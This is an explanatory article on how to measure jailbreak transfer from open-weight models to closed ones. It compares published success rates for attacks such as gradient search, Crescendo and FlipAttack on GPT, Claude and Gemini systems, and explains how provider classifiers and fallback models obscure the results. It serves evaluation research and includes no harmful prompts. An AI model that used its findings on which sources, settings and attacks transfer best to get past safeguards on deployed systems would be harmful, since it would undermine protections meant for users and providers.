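# Measuring how well jailbreaks transfer from open models to closed ones, and comparing the results with published figures

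## Background on jailbreaks, success rates and transfer

A jailbreak is an input written to make an AI model comply with a request that its safeguards are meant to block. Most of the research concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which developers train to refuse requests for things like weapon instructions or phishing messages. Researchers use jailbreaks to test how well that training holds up, and usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests on which an attack worked. In a transfer test, the tester prepares attack prompts using an open model, which anyone can download, then measures their ASR on a closed model, whose internals only its provider can inspect.

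Lin, Mu and colleagues (2024) distinguish jailbreaks from the older notion of an adversarial attack in *Against The Achilles' Heel*, a survey of attacks on generative models. An adversarial attack aims to produce a wrong output, such as a false label on a photograph, while a jailbreak aims to produce one that breaches safety guidelines. They call the difference subtle, but it greatly affects measurement, because a photograph has a correct label to check against, whereas someone has to decide whether a chatbot's answer broke a rule.

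### Preparing on one model, scoring on another

An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers that training produces) a tester can download, run locally and keep unchanged. A closed model is available only through its provider's service, which returns only the model's outputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe which techniques each kind of access allows. With queries alone, a tester can write attacks by hand, reuse prompts from another model, or run searches that don't need gradients (measures of how small changes to the input would shift the model's output). Computing gradients or working on the model's activations requires access to its internals.

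Much of the literature calls these two situations "white-box" and "black-box", though definitions differ slightly. Casper and colleagues define white-box access as full access to weights, activations and gradients. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one who also has the training data, and calls an attacker who has only the parameters gray-box. A downloadable model with private training data is therefore white-box by the first definition and gray-box by the second.

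In a transfer test, the tester generates or selects attack prompts on an open-weight model, called the source model, and scores them on a closed model, called the target model. The open model serves as the source because the tester can use the stronger search methods on it, query it as often as local hardware allows, and keep it unchanged over time. Queries to a closed model pass through a provider, who can bill, log or block them.

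Evaluators still have to score the attacks on the closed model, because that is the model in question. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which discusses access in AI auditing, calls query access the weakest form of access to a trained model but defends it as a minimum, since it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. Casper and colleagues are less satisfied with it, because the space of possible inputs is far too large to cover and the result depends on which inputs the evaluators thought to try. In a transfer test, then, a success is direct evidence about the closed model, but a failure may only mean that the prompts developed on the open model were poor.

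### What the rate counts

A judge is the person, rule or model that labels a response as a success or a failure. For n requests, with Jᵢ the judge's label for request i (1 for success, 0 for failure),

ASR = (1/n) × (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ).

The name is slightly misleading because n counts requests, not attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) stresses this, although its introduction describes the ASR as the fraction of attacks that a judge deemed successful. The paper later describes it more carefully as the fraction of attack goals met, where a goal is usually the harmful request itself.

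Counting successful requests instead of successful attempts can give a very different rate. Suppose a tester tries ten prompts on each of 100 requests, and the judge marks 60 of the 1,000 responses as successes. The share of successful attempts is 6%. If one success is enough to count a request as successful, the ASR is 30% when the 60 successes are spread over 30 requests, but 6% when they all fall on six requests.

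A transfer success rate depends on five things: the set of requests, the source model, the target model and its settings, the number of attempts allowed, and the judge. In a harmless example, both models have instructions never to reveal a café's lemonade recipe, and "Give me the lemonade recipe" is number 17 in a set of 100 requests for kitchen secrets.

The tester rewords number 17 until the source model gives the recipe, then keeps that wording fixed. The choice of source model affects how well the prompt transfers. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) got a far higher success rate on one closed Claude model with a prompt prepared on two families of open-weight models than with prompts prepared on only one of those families.

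The tester then sends the frozen prompt to the target. The target's settings include any standing instructions placed before the user's message, the maximum length of the answer, and the temperature, which controls how random the wording is. At a temperature above zero, the target can refuse a prompt on one attempt and comply with it on another, so the result can depend on how many times the tester sends it.

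Suppose the target replies, "Of course! Lemonade is a refreshing drink with a long history." The judge has to compare this reply with the original request, not the reworded prompt, because the tester wants to know whether the target gave the recipe. A judge that only looks for refusals would score the reply 1, while one that looks for quantities of sugar and lemon would score it 0. According to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), reported attack strength can depend substantially on the judge. The tester records the label as J₁₇ and moves on to number 18.

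### From image classifiers to chatbots

Transfer testing predates chatbots. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained several small networks to read handwritten digits, altered the images just enough for a given network to misread every one, and fed the altered images to the other networks. Many of the errors carried over, which they called cross-model generalization. Images altered against one simple classifier produced 87.1% errors on another that differed only in one training setting, but images altered against the second produced only 11.7% errors on the first. The first set also had larger alterations, which probably explains some of the gap. As a control, they added random noise of a comparable size, which caused errors on between 0% and 18.3% of images, depending on the network. Without such a control, a reader cannot tell how much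 of an error rate is due to the attack.

In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) described how transfer can be used in an attack. An attacker trains a substitute model, prepares adversarial inputs against it, and sends them to a victim model that the attacker knows very little about.

Later the same year Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested transfer on large image classifiers and on Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose model and training data they did not know. They used 100 images that all five of their own networks classified correctly, since an error on an image that a network already gets wrong is little evidence that an attack worked. Later tests of chatbots need a similar check. They also measured two kinds of success separately. When any wrong label counted,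 images prepared against one network fooled another between 61% and 95% of the time in their main experiment. When the second network had to output a particular wrong label chosen in advance, images prepared against a single network almost never transferred, but images prepared against several networks at once did so more often. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), which proposed a rival method, reports that even then only 18% of these targeted images transferred to Clarifai.

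Zou and colleagues applied the procedure to chatbots in 2023. They used 25 harmful requests to search for attack prompts on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open-weight chat models, then tested the prompts with 388 other requests on closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They claimed to be the first to show reliable transfer of automatically generated jailbreaks that work across many requests and models.

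That test changed both the requests and the model, and Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the literature uses "transfer" for both kinds of change. Lin and colleagues use the term more loosely. They define transferability as how an attack's ASR varies across models, and their definition doesn't include a source model. In a transfer test, "transfer" means going from a source model to a target model. A tester can use the same requests on both models or new ones on the target, and the resulting success rates measure different things.

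### Three claims and one number

Papers use an attack success rate (ASR) to support at least three kinds of claim, which need very different amounts of evidence: that a weakness exists, that one attack method beats another, and that one model is safer than another.

One genuine success is enough to show that a weakness exists. The 2023 paper reports success rates of 86.6% on GPT-3.5 and 2.1% on Claude 2. The Claude 2 figure represents only about eight requests out of 388, but it is as good evidence of a weakness as the GPT-3.5 figure, because Claude 2 complied with none of the requests when there was no attack. The strength of this evidence depends on whether those eight responses really contained what the requests asked for, and hardly at all on the percentage. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism.

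A claim that one method beats another is harder to support, because everything except the method has to be held equal or shown not to matter. In a transfer test, this includes the source model. A new method can score higher than an old one only because it was prepared on a better source model.

A transfer rate is hard to use as evidence that one model is safer than another. The gap between 86.6% and 2.1% doesn't necessarily show how much safer Claude 2 was. Zou and colleagues themselves suggest that their prompts did well on GPT models because Vicuna's makers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. If so, some of the gap reflects how similar the source and target models are. They also got Claude 2 to comply in individual cases by adding a manual step, which the 2.1% excludes. The low figure is therefore compatible with either a robust model or a vulnerable one that this set of prompts suited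 badly.

### The estimate and the quantity behind it

Chouldechova and colleagues offer a way to think about when such comparisons hold. In their example, a new jailbreak reaches an ASR of 65% on a system where a competing one reaches 40%. These figures describe the responses collected, but calling the new jailbreak superior is a claim about requests and responses nobody has tested. The researchers compare this with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those running the trial use the 65% to estimate the chance of survival in the wider population of patients, not just to describe the people enrolled.

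For a jailbreak, the quantity behind the rate is what they call the attack success probability:

α = the probability that s(R; P) = 1,

where P is a request drawn from the whole population of requests that the tester cares about, R is the target's response when the tester applies the attack to P under stated conditions, and s is the true criterion of success, the verdict an ideal expert would give. The measured ASR puts stand-ins in two places. A list of n requests stands in for the population, and the judge J stands in for s. In the lemonade case, α concerns every kitchen secret someone might try to extract, and whether each one truly came out.

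Two ASRs can be incomparable for two separate reasons. The first is that they may estimate different kinds of probability, which Chouldechova and colleagues call a lack of conceptual coherence. They compare this to a medical trial that sets two-year survival on one treatment against three-year survival on the other, a problem that enrolling more patients would not fix. They find the same problem in a published comparison of jailbreaks, where one method got a single response per request and the other got 392.

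A comparison can still be informative when one method gets more tries than the other. Extra tries can only help a method, so if the method with a single response had scored higher on the same requests, target and judge, the difference in tries could not have explained its lead. In the published comparison, the method with 392 tries scored higher, so the result does not show which method would do better with equal tries.

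The other failure is one of measurement validity, where the probabilities are of the same kind but the list of requests or the judge distorts the measurements, perhaps more for one model than for another. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) makes the same distinction, separating choices about attempts and aggregation from the accuracy of the judge.

A precise definition of undesirable behaviour is also not enough on its own. Chouldechova and colleagues note that one could define it as any response containing the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply that rule without error, but the resulting ASR would have no bearing on safety.

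Benchmarks such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench help studies follow the same procedure by fixing the requests and much of the set-up. Chouldechova and colleagues think a shared procedure is not enough to make results comparable. If a developer has trained a new version of a model on the benchmark's own questions, the same procedure measures different things in the old and new versions. They also think tests in English and French can be comparable even though the wording differs, provided both use the same definition of what they measure. Checking whether results are comparable requires knowing how each figure was calculated, but they found in their literature review that papers often define the ASR ambiguously and leave its computation out of the accompanying code.

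## The steps from source to target, and which prompts are counted

A transfer test has seven steps. The tester chooses the harmful requests, sets some aside for tuning, produces attack prompts on the source model, freezes the prompts, sends them to the target model, has a judge label the responses, and turns the labels into a rate. The target should not influence any step before it receives the prompts. If its responses help shape or select them, the test becomes partly a direct attack on the closed model, and the result no longer shows how well prompts made on an open model transfer.

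In the last step, the tester can get very different "transfer rates" from the same labels, depending on which prompts they count.

### One test from start to finish

The test in *Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) follows this order closely. The paper changes the gradient-based search that Zou and colleagues used in 2023 and compares the changed version with a slightly improved version of the original.

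Yang and colleagues take their requests from HarmBench, using 20 for the search and the benchmark's standard set of 200 for the test. Testers use separate requests because a search can find wording that suits the requests it worked on and does little for others. Yang and colleagues call the 20 a subset but don't say whether they are also among the 200, which could matter when the success rate is low. On GPT-4, their method succeeds on 27 of the 200 requests, or 13.5%. In the worst case, those 27 would include all 20 search requests, and the rate on the other 180 would be only 3.9%. This is unlikely, since the same prompts also worked on GPT-4 with requests from two other collections.

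A split by exact wording can still leave near-copies on both sides. In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed exact duplicates before dividing their data but kept requests with similar meanings, because they wanted their prompt generator to cope with different phrasings of the same intent. That aim is reasonable, but keeping similar requests makes the test weaker evidence about entirely new kinds of request.

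For the third step, Yang and colleagues run their search on Llama-3-8B, an open-weight chat model from Meta. The search produces one piece of text intended to work with every request, and the tester doesn't adjust it for individual requests. Yang and colleagues then repeat the procedure with an older Meta model, Llama-2-7B, as the source.

The tester has to freeze everything they control, including standing instructions and the order of the messages, and has to freeze the prompts in the form the target will receive. The search in *JailBound* adjusts the lists of numbers by which the source model represents words, and the tester has to convert the result back into text before another model can read it. A source rate measured before this conversion would describe prompts that the target never saw. In one check, Wu and colleagues found that the conversion lowered the average success rate from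 37.1% to 30.3%.

Yang and colleagues send their finished prompts to seven target models. Five are open-weight, and two are closed: GPT-3.5-Turbo-0125 and GPT-4-1106-Preview, dated versions of two OpenAI models. A classifier supplied with HarmBench labels each response. They run every experiment three times and report the average share of the 200 requests that succeeded:

| Model | Original search, Llama-3 source | New search, Llama-3 source | New search, Llama-2 source |
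|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 31.5% (source) | 85.2% (source) | 5.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.2% | 21.0% | 77.8% (source) |
| Gemma-7B | 0.3% | 10.7% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2-7B | 31.5% | 87.5% | 81.8% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 24.0% | 58.8% | 67.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 17.8% | 88.2% | 82.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8% | 72.2% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4 | 5.8% | 13.5% | 16.7% |
| Average of the seven targets | 18.4% | 50.3% | 49.9% |

The paper's headline result is a rise in the average rate from 18.4% to 50.3% across seven models, five of which are open. The individual results are more useful for closed models, because no single model's rate is especially close to 50.3%. The rate is 72.2% on GPT-3.5 and 13.5% on GPT-4. Two of the open models, Vicuna and Qwen2, account for more than half of the improvement in the average. On GPT-4, the new search more than doubles the rate, but the increase is only 7.7 percentage points.

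An average over targets also depends on which models the tester included. If Yang and colleagues had left out Gemma and GPT-4, the same attack would have averaged 65.5% instead of 50.3%. Even the two averages for the new search, 50.3% and 49.9%, cover slightly different sets of targets, because each source model is a target for the other.

The definition of the average can also change within a paper. Yang and colleagues include the source model in their averages for the two other collections of requests. For one of these, WildAttack (217 requests), the average is 49.8% with the source model and 46.1% without it.

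### How the target's responses get into the prompts

The most obvious leak occurs when an attack consults the target while searching for prompts. Many attacks hold a conversation with a model and use its replies to decide what to write next. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA*, compared several such attacks with their own, which trains a model to write a series of messages in advance. To make the comparison fair, they had most of the conversational attacks talk to GPT-4.1-mini, a closed OpenAI model, then replayed the attacker's messages to each model tested.

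This treats the conversation partner as a setting of the attack, which is a sensible way to make such different methods comparable. But the partner, GPT-4.1-mini, was also one of the models tested. The messages replayed to the two smaller open models came from a conversation with GPT-4.1-mini, so the result is a kind of transfer rate, though from a closed model to an open one. When GPT-4.1-mini was the target, the result measured a replayed direct attack, because the same model had helped produce the messages.

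One of these attacks, Crescendo, succeeds on 48.5% of requests on GPT-4.1-mini and on 36.0% and 35.2% on the two open models. Some of this gap may come from Crescendo tailoring its messages to GPT-4.1-mini's replies. But Jigsaw Puzzle, which follows a fixed script whatever the target replies, also does better on GPT-4.1-mini than on either open model, so GPT-4.1-mini may simply be more vulnerable to attacks spread over several messages.

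Feng and colleagues point out that their own method did better than the conversational attacks without having this contact. But its training used GPT-4.1-mini to score an open model's responses for how well they matched the request, how risky they were and how much detail they gave. This is a milder form of contact, because the training never used GPT-4.1-mini's own decisions to comply or refuse. Still, the method learned to produce answers that GPT-4.1-mini rated as harmful and useful, and a cleaner test would have used a scorer unrelated to the target.

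A tester can also use the target's responses to choose between finished prompts. Suppose the search on the source yields ten candidates, and the tester sends all ten to the closed model and reports the best one. The target's responses determined which prompt was reported, even though they played no part in writing it. They also influence the result when a tester rewords only the prompts that the target refused, or adjusts the search until the success rate on the target goes up.

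Yang and colleagues tested a search setting that determines how much of a planned opening to the answer the search tries to make the model produce. For prompts made on Llama-3, changing this setting raised the success rate on Llama-2 from 2.5% to 21%, while the rate on Llama-3 itself rose only from 71.8% to 85.2%. They justify their choice of value with measurements on the source model, so the choice doesn't depend on the target. Choosing it because of the 21% would have leaked information about the target into the search, even though no prompt would have changed after the search ended.

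Testers who need to choose between candidates can use a second open-weight model and save the closed one for the final measurement. If they choose using the closed model's responses, they can still publish the result, but they should describe it as a direct attack and report the number of queries.

An attack that takes several messages counts as a frozen prompt if the tester would send the same messages whatever the target replied. Feng and colleagues' method qualifies because the attacker writes all the messages, up to seven, before the conversation starts. The target's replies become part of the conversation, so each model reads the later messages in a different context. The judge looks only at the last reply.

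Leaks can also involve the requests, when a method is tested on ones used to train it. Feng and colleagues trained their attacker on 80% of AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests published by Zou and colleagues, but their main tables give results for all 520, including the roughly 416 used in training. They say they did this to match the other methods, and they report the training and test portions separately in an appendix. Their HarmBench results are a better guide to new requests, since they didn't train on that benchmark. On GPT-4.1-mini, the method succeeds on 79.8% of 159 HarmBench requests, compared with 83.3% on AdvBench. The small gap is hard to interpret because the two benchmarks had different judges, but the high rate on HarmBench shows that the method doesn't depend on being trained on the requests used to test it.

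### Four rates from the same responses

Once the judge has labelled the responses, there are several ways to count them. For each request i, let Sᵢ be 1 if the prompt succeeded on the source and 0 if it failed, and let Tᵢ be the same for the target. Let Uᵢ be 1 if the target answered the plain request, with no attack applied. For n requests:

Overall transfer rate = (T₁ + … + Tₙ) / n

Conditional transfer rate = (S₁T₁ + … + SₙTₙ) / (S₁ + … + Sₙ)

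Rate of success on both models = (S₁T₁ + … + SₙTₙ) / n

Gain over the plain-request rate = (T₁ + … + Tₙ) / n − (U₁ + … + Uₙ) / n

The overall rate includes every request in the test, whether or not its prompt worked on the source. The conditional rate includes only requests whose prompts worked on the source. The third rate divides the successes from the conditional rate by the total number of requests, so it equals the source success rate multiplied by the conditional rate.

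Suppose a tester compares two methods on 200 requests, and each method produces one prompt per request. Method A's prompts succeed on the source for 120 requests. On the target, 36 of those 120 prompts succeed, as do 4 of the 80 that failed on the source. Method B's prompts succeed on the source for 20 requests. Ten of those 20 prompts also succeed on the target, and none of the other 180 do.

| | Method A | Method B |
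|---|---|---|
| Source success rate | 120/200 = 60% | 20/200 = 10% |
| Overall transfer rate | 40/200 = 20% | 10/200 = 5% |
| Conditional transfer rate | 36/120 = 30% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Success on both models | 36/200 = 18% | 10/200 = 5% |

Method A gets the target to comply with four times as many requests, yet method B has the higher conditional rate. Both rankings are correct because the overall rate measures the share of all prompts on the list that work on the closed model, while the conditional rate counts only prompts that have already worked on the open one. The conditional rate matters to an attacker who tests every prompt on the open model first and sends only the successful ones to the closed model, which is the reason Feng and colleagues give for using it.

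Comparing methods by their conditional rates introduces a selection problem. Method B's 20 successes on the source model may be the 20 easiest requests in the set. If method A also succeeded on those 20, it might have transferred just as well or better on them. A fairer comparison would use only the requests on which both methods succeeded on the source model, and would report how many there were.

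A conditional rate also excludes prompts that fail on the source but work on the target, which can be a large group. In Yang and colleagues' test, the original search succeeded on 31.5% of requests on its source, Llama-3, and 46.8% on GPT-3.5. At least 15.3% of requests, about 31 out of 200, must therefore have failed on Llama-3 and succeeded on GPT-3.5.

The conditional rate can be bounded even when a paper gives only the source rate and the overall rate. The share of requests that succeed on both models can't be larger than the smaller of the two rates. It also can't be smaller than their sum minus 100%, because two large groups drawn from the same 200 requests must overlap. With the new search and Llama-3 as the source, the rates are 85.2% on the source and 72.2% on GPT-3.5. If the averages are treated as a single run, between 57.4% and 72.2% of requests succeeded on both. Dividing by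 the source rate gives a conditional rate between 67.4% and 84.7%. For GPT-4, the conditional rate is at most 15.8%. For the original search on GPT-3.5, the published rates are consistent with any conditional rate from 0% to 100%.

### Which rate papers report

*JailBound* and *SEMA* both measure transfer to closed models, but with different denominators. *JailBound* defines its "transfer success rate" as the ordinary ASR on the target over all attacks prepared on the source, which makes it an overall rate. The "transfer attack success rate" in *SEMA* is conditional, because it counts only the prompts that succeeded on the source. Despite their similar names, the two rates can't be meaningfully compared side by side in a table.

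A paper's wording often doesn't make clear which prompts were counted. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) introduce their attack as one they tested on three open models and transferred to two closed ones. This could mean that they transferred every prompt or only the successful ones, so the reader needs the formula. The word "target" can also be confusing, because in the description of their search it means the model whose internal attention scores guide the search. A closed service doesn't return those scores, so in a transfer test that model is the source.

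Feng and colleagues publish enough data to show how much the denominator matters. The next table uses their AdvBench results, with Llama-3.1-8B as the source and GPT-4.1-mini as the target. They report the first three columns. The last column is the success rate on the target among prompts that failed on the source, and is calculated from the other three on the assumption that they all describe the same prompts.

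| Method | Source rate | Overall rate on target | Conditional rate | Rate on target after failing on source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw Puzzle | 36.7% | 58.7% | 58.6% | 58.8% |
| Crescendo | 35.2% | 48.5% | 77.0% | 33.0% |
| FlipAttack | 1.2% | 31.4% | 33.3% | 31.4% |
| ADV-LLM | 63.7% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 0.9% |
| SEMA | 77.2% | 83.3% | 91.1% | 56.9% |

These real attacks show the same reversal as the worked example. Jigsaw Puzzle has the higher overall rate and Crescendo the higher conditional rate, even though they do about equally well on the source. The last column helps explain why. A Jigsaw Puzzle prompt is just as likely to work on GPT-4.1-mini whether or not it worked on Llama, so trying it on Llama first doesn't help. A Crescendo prompt that worked on Llama is more than twice as likely to work on GPT-4.1-mini as one that didn't. This may be because Jigsaw Puzzle uses the same script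 for every request while Crescendo's conversations vary in quality, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

A conditional rate can be based on very few prompts, as the results for FlipAttack, which rewrites the request by a fixed rule, show. Its source rate of 1.2% is about six requests out of 520, so the conditional rate of 33.3% looks like two successes out of six. The overall rate of 31.4% represents about 163 successes, nearly all of which the conditional rate excludes. On HarmBench, FlipAttack had no successes on another source, Qwen2.5-3B, and Feng and colleagues leave the conditional rate blank because it would mean dividing by zero.

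By contrast, ADV-LLM, a model trained to write additions to a request, works well on the open model but almost never on the closed one. Either transfer rate shows this, but the source rate of 63.7% would be very misleading on its own.

It is safest to publish all four counts for each pair of models: the number of prompts that succeeded on both, only on the source, only on the target, and on neither. Readers can then compute whichever rate they need. For method A in the worked example, the counts are 36, 84, 4 and 76.

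### Requests that the target answers anyway

None of these counts shows that the attack caused the success. If the closed model would have answered the plain request, without the attack, then a prompt that gets the same answer isn't a jailbreak. If the source model would have answered it too, the request wrongly counts as a clear case of transfer. The tester therefore has to send the plain requests as well, to the same version of the target with the same settings, judge and number of attempts.

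Chouldechova and colleagues found plain-request rates of 31% to 52% for a widely used set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, partly because many of the requests didn't break any policy. An attack that scored 45% on such a set might have achieved nothing, though the same score would be a serious finding if the target had refused every plain request.

The gain over the plain-request rate can hide changes in both directions. Suppose the target in the worked example answers 30 of the 200 plain requests, a rate of 15%. Method A succeeds on 40, so its gain is only 5 percentage points. If 25 of the original 30 still succeed under the attack, then method A succeeds on 15 requests that the target first refused and fails on 5 that it first answered. Its success rate on the 170 requests first refused is therefore 8.8%. This rate is probably the best measure of the attack's own effect, and counting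 only refused requests resembles Liu and colleagues' restriction to correctly classified images.

In practice, too, attacks make some prompts fail that would have worked unchanged. Odd wording may confuse the target or make it refuse a request that it would otherwise have answered. Wu and colleagues report their prompts' success rates before and after a search on the source model optimized them. On GLM-4-9B-Chat, an open model, the rate fell from 34.5% to 29.2% after one version of the search optimized the prompts on Qwen2.5-14B. On Llama-3.2-11B, it fell from 23.8% to 18.8%. The optimization made the prompts less effective on GLM-4-9B-Chat, but 29.2% taken alone would look like moderate transfer.

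Those starting prompts were already jailbreaks, so they are not a substitute for plain requests. A full test would include both plain requests, to show how the target responds without any attack, and the unoptimized starting prompts, to show how much the search on the source added. Wu and colleagues don't give the starting rate for any closed model, so their closed-model results can't be broken down this way.

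Yang and colleagues don't report plain-request rates, which makes some of their results hard to interpret. They tried the prompts prepared on Llama-3 with two more collections of requests: 320 from AIR-Bench, which draws on regulations and policy documents, and the 217 from WildAttack. The rates on the closed models changed enormously:

| Target | HarmBench | AIR-Bench | WildAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
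| GPT-3.5 | 72.2% | 85.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 13.5% | 59.4% | 15.4% |

GPT-4 looks far safer than GPT-3.5 on HarmBench and slightly less safe on WildAttack. One likely reason for the high AIR-Bench rate is that GPT-4 is more willing to answer those requests even without a jailbreak. The original search also did much better on AIR-Bench, with 28.1% on GPT-4 against 5.8% on HarmBench. But the prompts could also suit AIR-Bench's style of question, and there is no way to tell without results for the plain requests.

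### Choosing the source and the targets

Researchers studying image models had already found that the choice of targets can change which attack looks best. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023), Yu, Gu and colleagues retested 12 attack methods on 18 image models of four types. Earlier work had mostly tested transfer between models of one type, which share many design features. On this wider set, the ranking of the methods changed, and the researchers concluded that earlier studies had often overestimated transfer.

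Chatbot studies have the same weakness if their targets are mostly small open models with light safety training. Yang and colleagues observe that their prompts transfer well to models with weaker safeguards than the source and poorly to those with similar or stronger ones. The transfer rate between two models also depends on the direction. Prompts made on Llama-3 succeed on 21.0% of requests on Llama-2, compared with only 5.2% in the other direction. Szegedy and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry between digit classifiers in 2013.

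Angell and colleagues (2025) studied how to predict which source model will work for a given target, using 20 open-weight models, 10,329 inputs and 10 responses to each input. The 20 models form 380 pairs of a source and a different target, far more than most papers cover. Collecting ten responses also shows how strongly a prompt works on the source in finer detail than a single success or failure would. They found that the attack's strength on the source and the similarity between the two models both predict transfer.

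The first finding fits the SEMA results for Crescendo, where success on the source made success on the target more likely. In *JailBound*, Wu and colleagues found the opposite when they ran two versions of their search on Qwen2.5-14B. One version favoured stable, highly effective prompts and succeeded on 71.6% of requests on the source. The other favoured prompts near the boundary between refusal and compliance and succeeded on only 48.4%, yet it transferred better to every target, open or closed. They suggest that the stronger prompts may have fitted the source too closely. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because a factor can predict transfer across many attacks and models and still fail to rank two versions of one search on one source.

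Similarity is also hard to judge, and sharing a developer isn't enough to establish it. In *JailBound*, the first version of the search reached 31.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family as the source, but 48.1% on Yi-6B, which comes from a different company. Yi-6B was also the more vulnerable of the two before optimization, so the comparison can't separate the effect of similarity from that of weak safeguards, and Wu and colleagues don't claim that it does. Angell and colleagues measured similarity more directly by comparing models' internal representations of text.

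That measure requires access to the internals of both models, and Angell and colleagues tested no closed targets. Their results are a good reason to try several source models, as Zou and colleagues did with Vicuna and Guanaco, and to report each one separately. The same two factors may not predict transfer to a commercial chatbot, which may have filters and hidden instructions around the model.

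## What a closed system lets the evaluator see

A tester who sends a prompt to a closed model is testing a whole service. The provider may add its own instructions to the prompt, run filters on it, send it to a different model, or stop the answer partway. The tester sees only the prompt they sent and the response, so they often have to guess which part of the service caused a refusal.

### One request through a commercial service

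Suppose the café's assistant from the lemonade example runs on a commercial service whose provider also wants to keep the recipe secret. The tester sends the frozen prompt for request 17.

The service can put the provider's standing instructions in front of a tester's prompt, and the tester may not see them. Two testers who send identical prompts on different days may therefore not know whether the model received the same text.

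A filter, usually a separate model called a classifier, can then check whether the prompt is allowed. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, six Claude models have classifiers that can decline a request. The response to a declined request has status code 200, which normally means success, and gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping. If the classifier acted before the model wrote anything, the response contains no text. The response can also name a policy area, such as cyber or biological harm.

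The tester therefore knows that the request triggered a classifier, but not necessarily that it was classified as harmful. Two of Anthropic's five policy areas have little to do with harm. One covers help with developing competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. The other covers prompts that ask the model to write out its internal reasoning in the reply, for instance in a scratchpad section. A jailbreak prompt that includes a scratchpad could trigger this rule whatever it asked for, and the tester would record a failed transfer without learning how the model would have responded.

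The service may also pass the request to a different model. Anthropic's customers have to switch this option on, and the response then names the model that answered. They can list the substitutes themselves or let Anthropic choose by policy area, but Anthropic doesn't publish its choices for each model. OpenAI has rerouted requests without customers asking it to. *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's guide to safeguards on its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, said that the company was sending a very small portion of traffic to a fallback model. Only a test version of its command-line coding tool then showed users a message about the switch, and OpenAI promised the same message in its other tools within days. A tester using one of those other tools before then could have recorded the fallback model's answers as GPT-5.3-Codex's.

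Even if the request reaches the intended model, the model may refuse in its own words. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* separates these refusals, which arrive as ordinary text, from classifier refusals and from error codes for input that fails validation. OpenAI labels each piece of a reply as either text or a refusal. A tester can use these labels to count the different kinds of refusal, but can't tell from them why the model refused.

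Many models also write out some reasoning before they answer, and the provider may hide all or part of it. Anthropic offers a summary, which may leave out the step a tester cares about, such as the one that identifies a question about lemonade as a trick.

Finally, a filter can check the reply. Anthropic's classifiers can stop a reply partway through, after the tester has received its opening. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, OpenAI may hold back its reply to a user it finds suspicious while it runs extra checks, and the user gets no text if the reply fails them.

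When a request comes back empty, the prompt may have failed to jailbreak the model, or it may have worked and a filter blocked the harmful output. Both cases are equally good for a customer worried about leaks, but they are opposite results for a researcher measuring transfer, because the jailbreak transferred only in the second.

### Low transfer rates with several possible causes

The *JailBound* results show how hard it is to separate the causes. Wu and colleagues prepared prompts on Qwen2.5-14B and sent them to 45 other models, nine of them closed. The table gives the overall transfer rate for the nine closed models, with three open models for comparison. The columns correspond to the two versions of their search, one for stable prompts and one for boundary prompts.

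| Target | Stable prompts | Boundary prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.7% | 21.3% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.1% | 25.5% | 20.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B (open) | 18.8% | 29.2% | 24.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.9% | 29.5% | 24.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (open) | 21.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 35.6% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 25.5% | 40.3% | 32.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.9% | 43.5% | 36.2% |
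| GPT-4o | 28.1% | 44.5% | 36.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.4% | 46.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.2% | 56.8% | 47.5% |
| OpenChat-3.6-8B (open) | 57.4% | 78.0% | 67.7% |

Wu and colleagues place the Anthropic and OpenAI systems in the lowest range. They suggest that filters, other safeguards around the deployed models, model size and differences in safety training could all contribute, but they say these are only hypotheses and that their experiments don't isolate any of them.

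The open models support this caution because they show that a low transfer rate is possible without a filter. Llama-3.2-11B, which anyone can run without a provider's filter, has almost the same rate as Claude Haiku 4.5. Being closed also doesn't guarantee a low rate, since eight of the 36 open targets have a lower average than GPT-4o.

Filters could still explain some of the differences between closed models, even those from one company. A May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* advised developers who often ran into classifier refusals on Sonnet 4.5 to try Haiku 4.5, because it had different usage restrictions. Prompts transferred slightly better to Haiku than to Sonnet, as they would if Sonnet had a stricter filter. But Sonnet is also the larger and more capable model, and the model itself may refuse more often. A tester could help separate these explanations by reporting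 how many prompts the classifier blocked and how many the model refused in its own words, since Anthropic's responses distinguish the two.

### Attacks with and without filters

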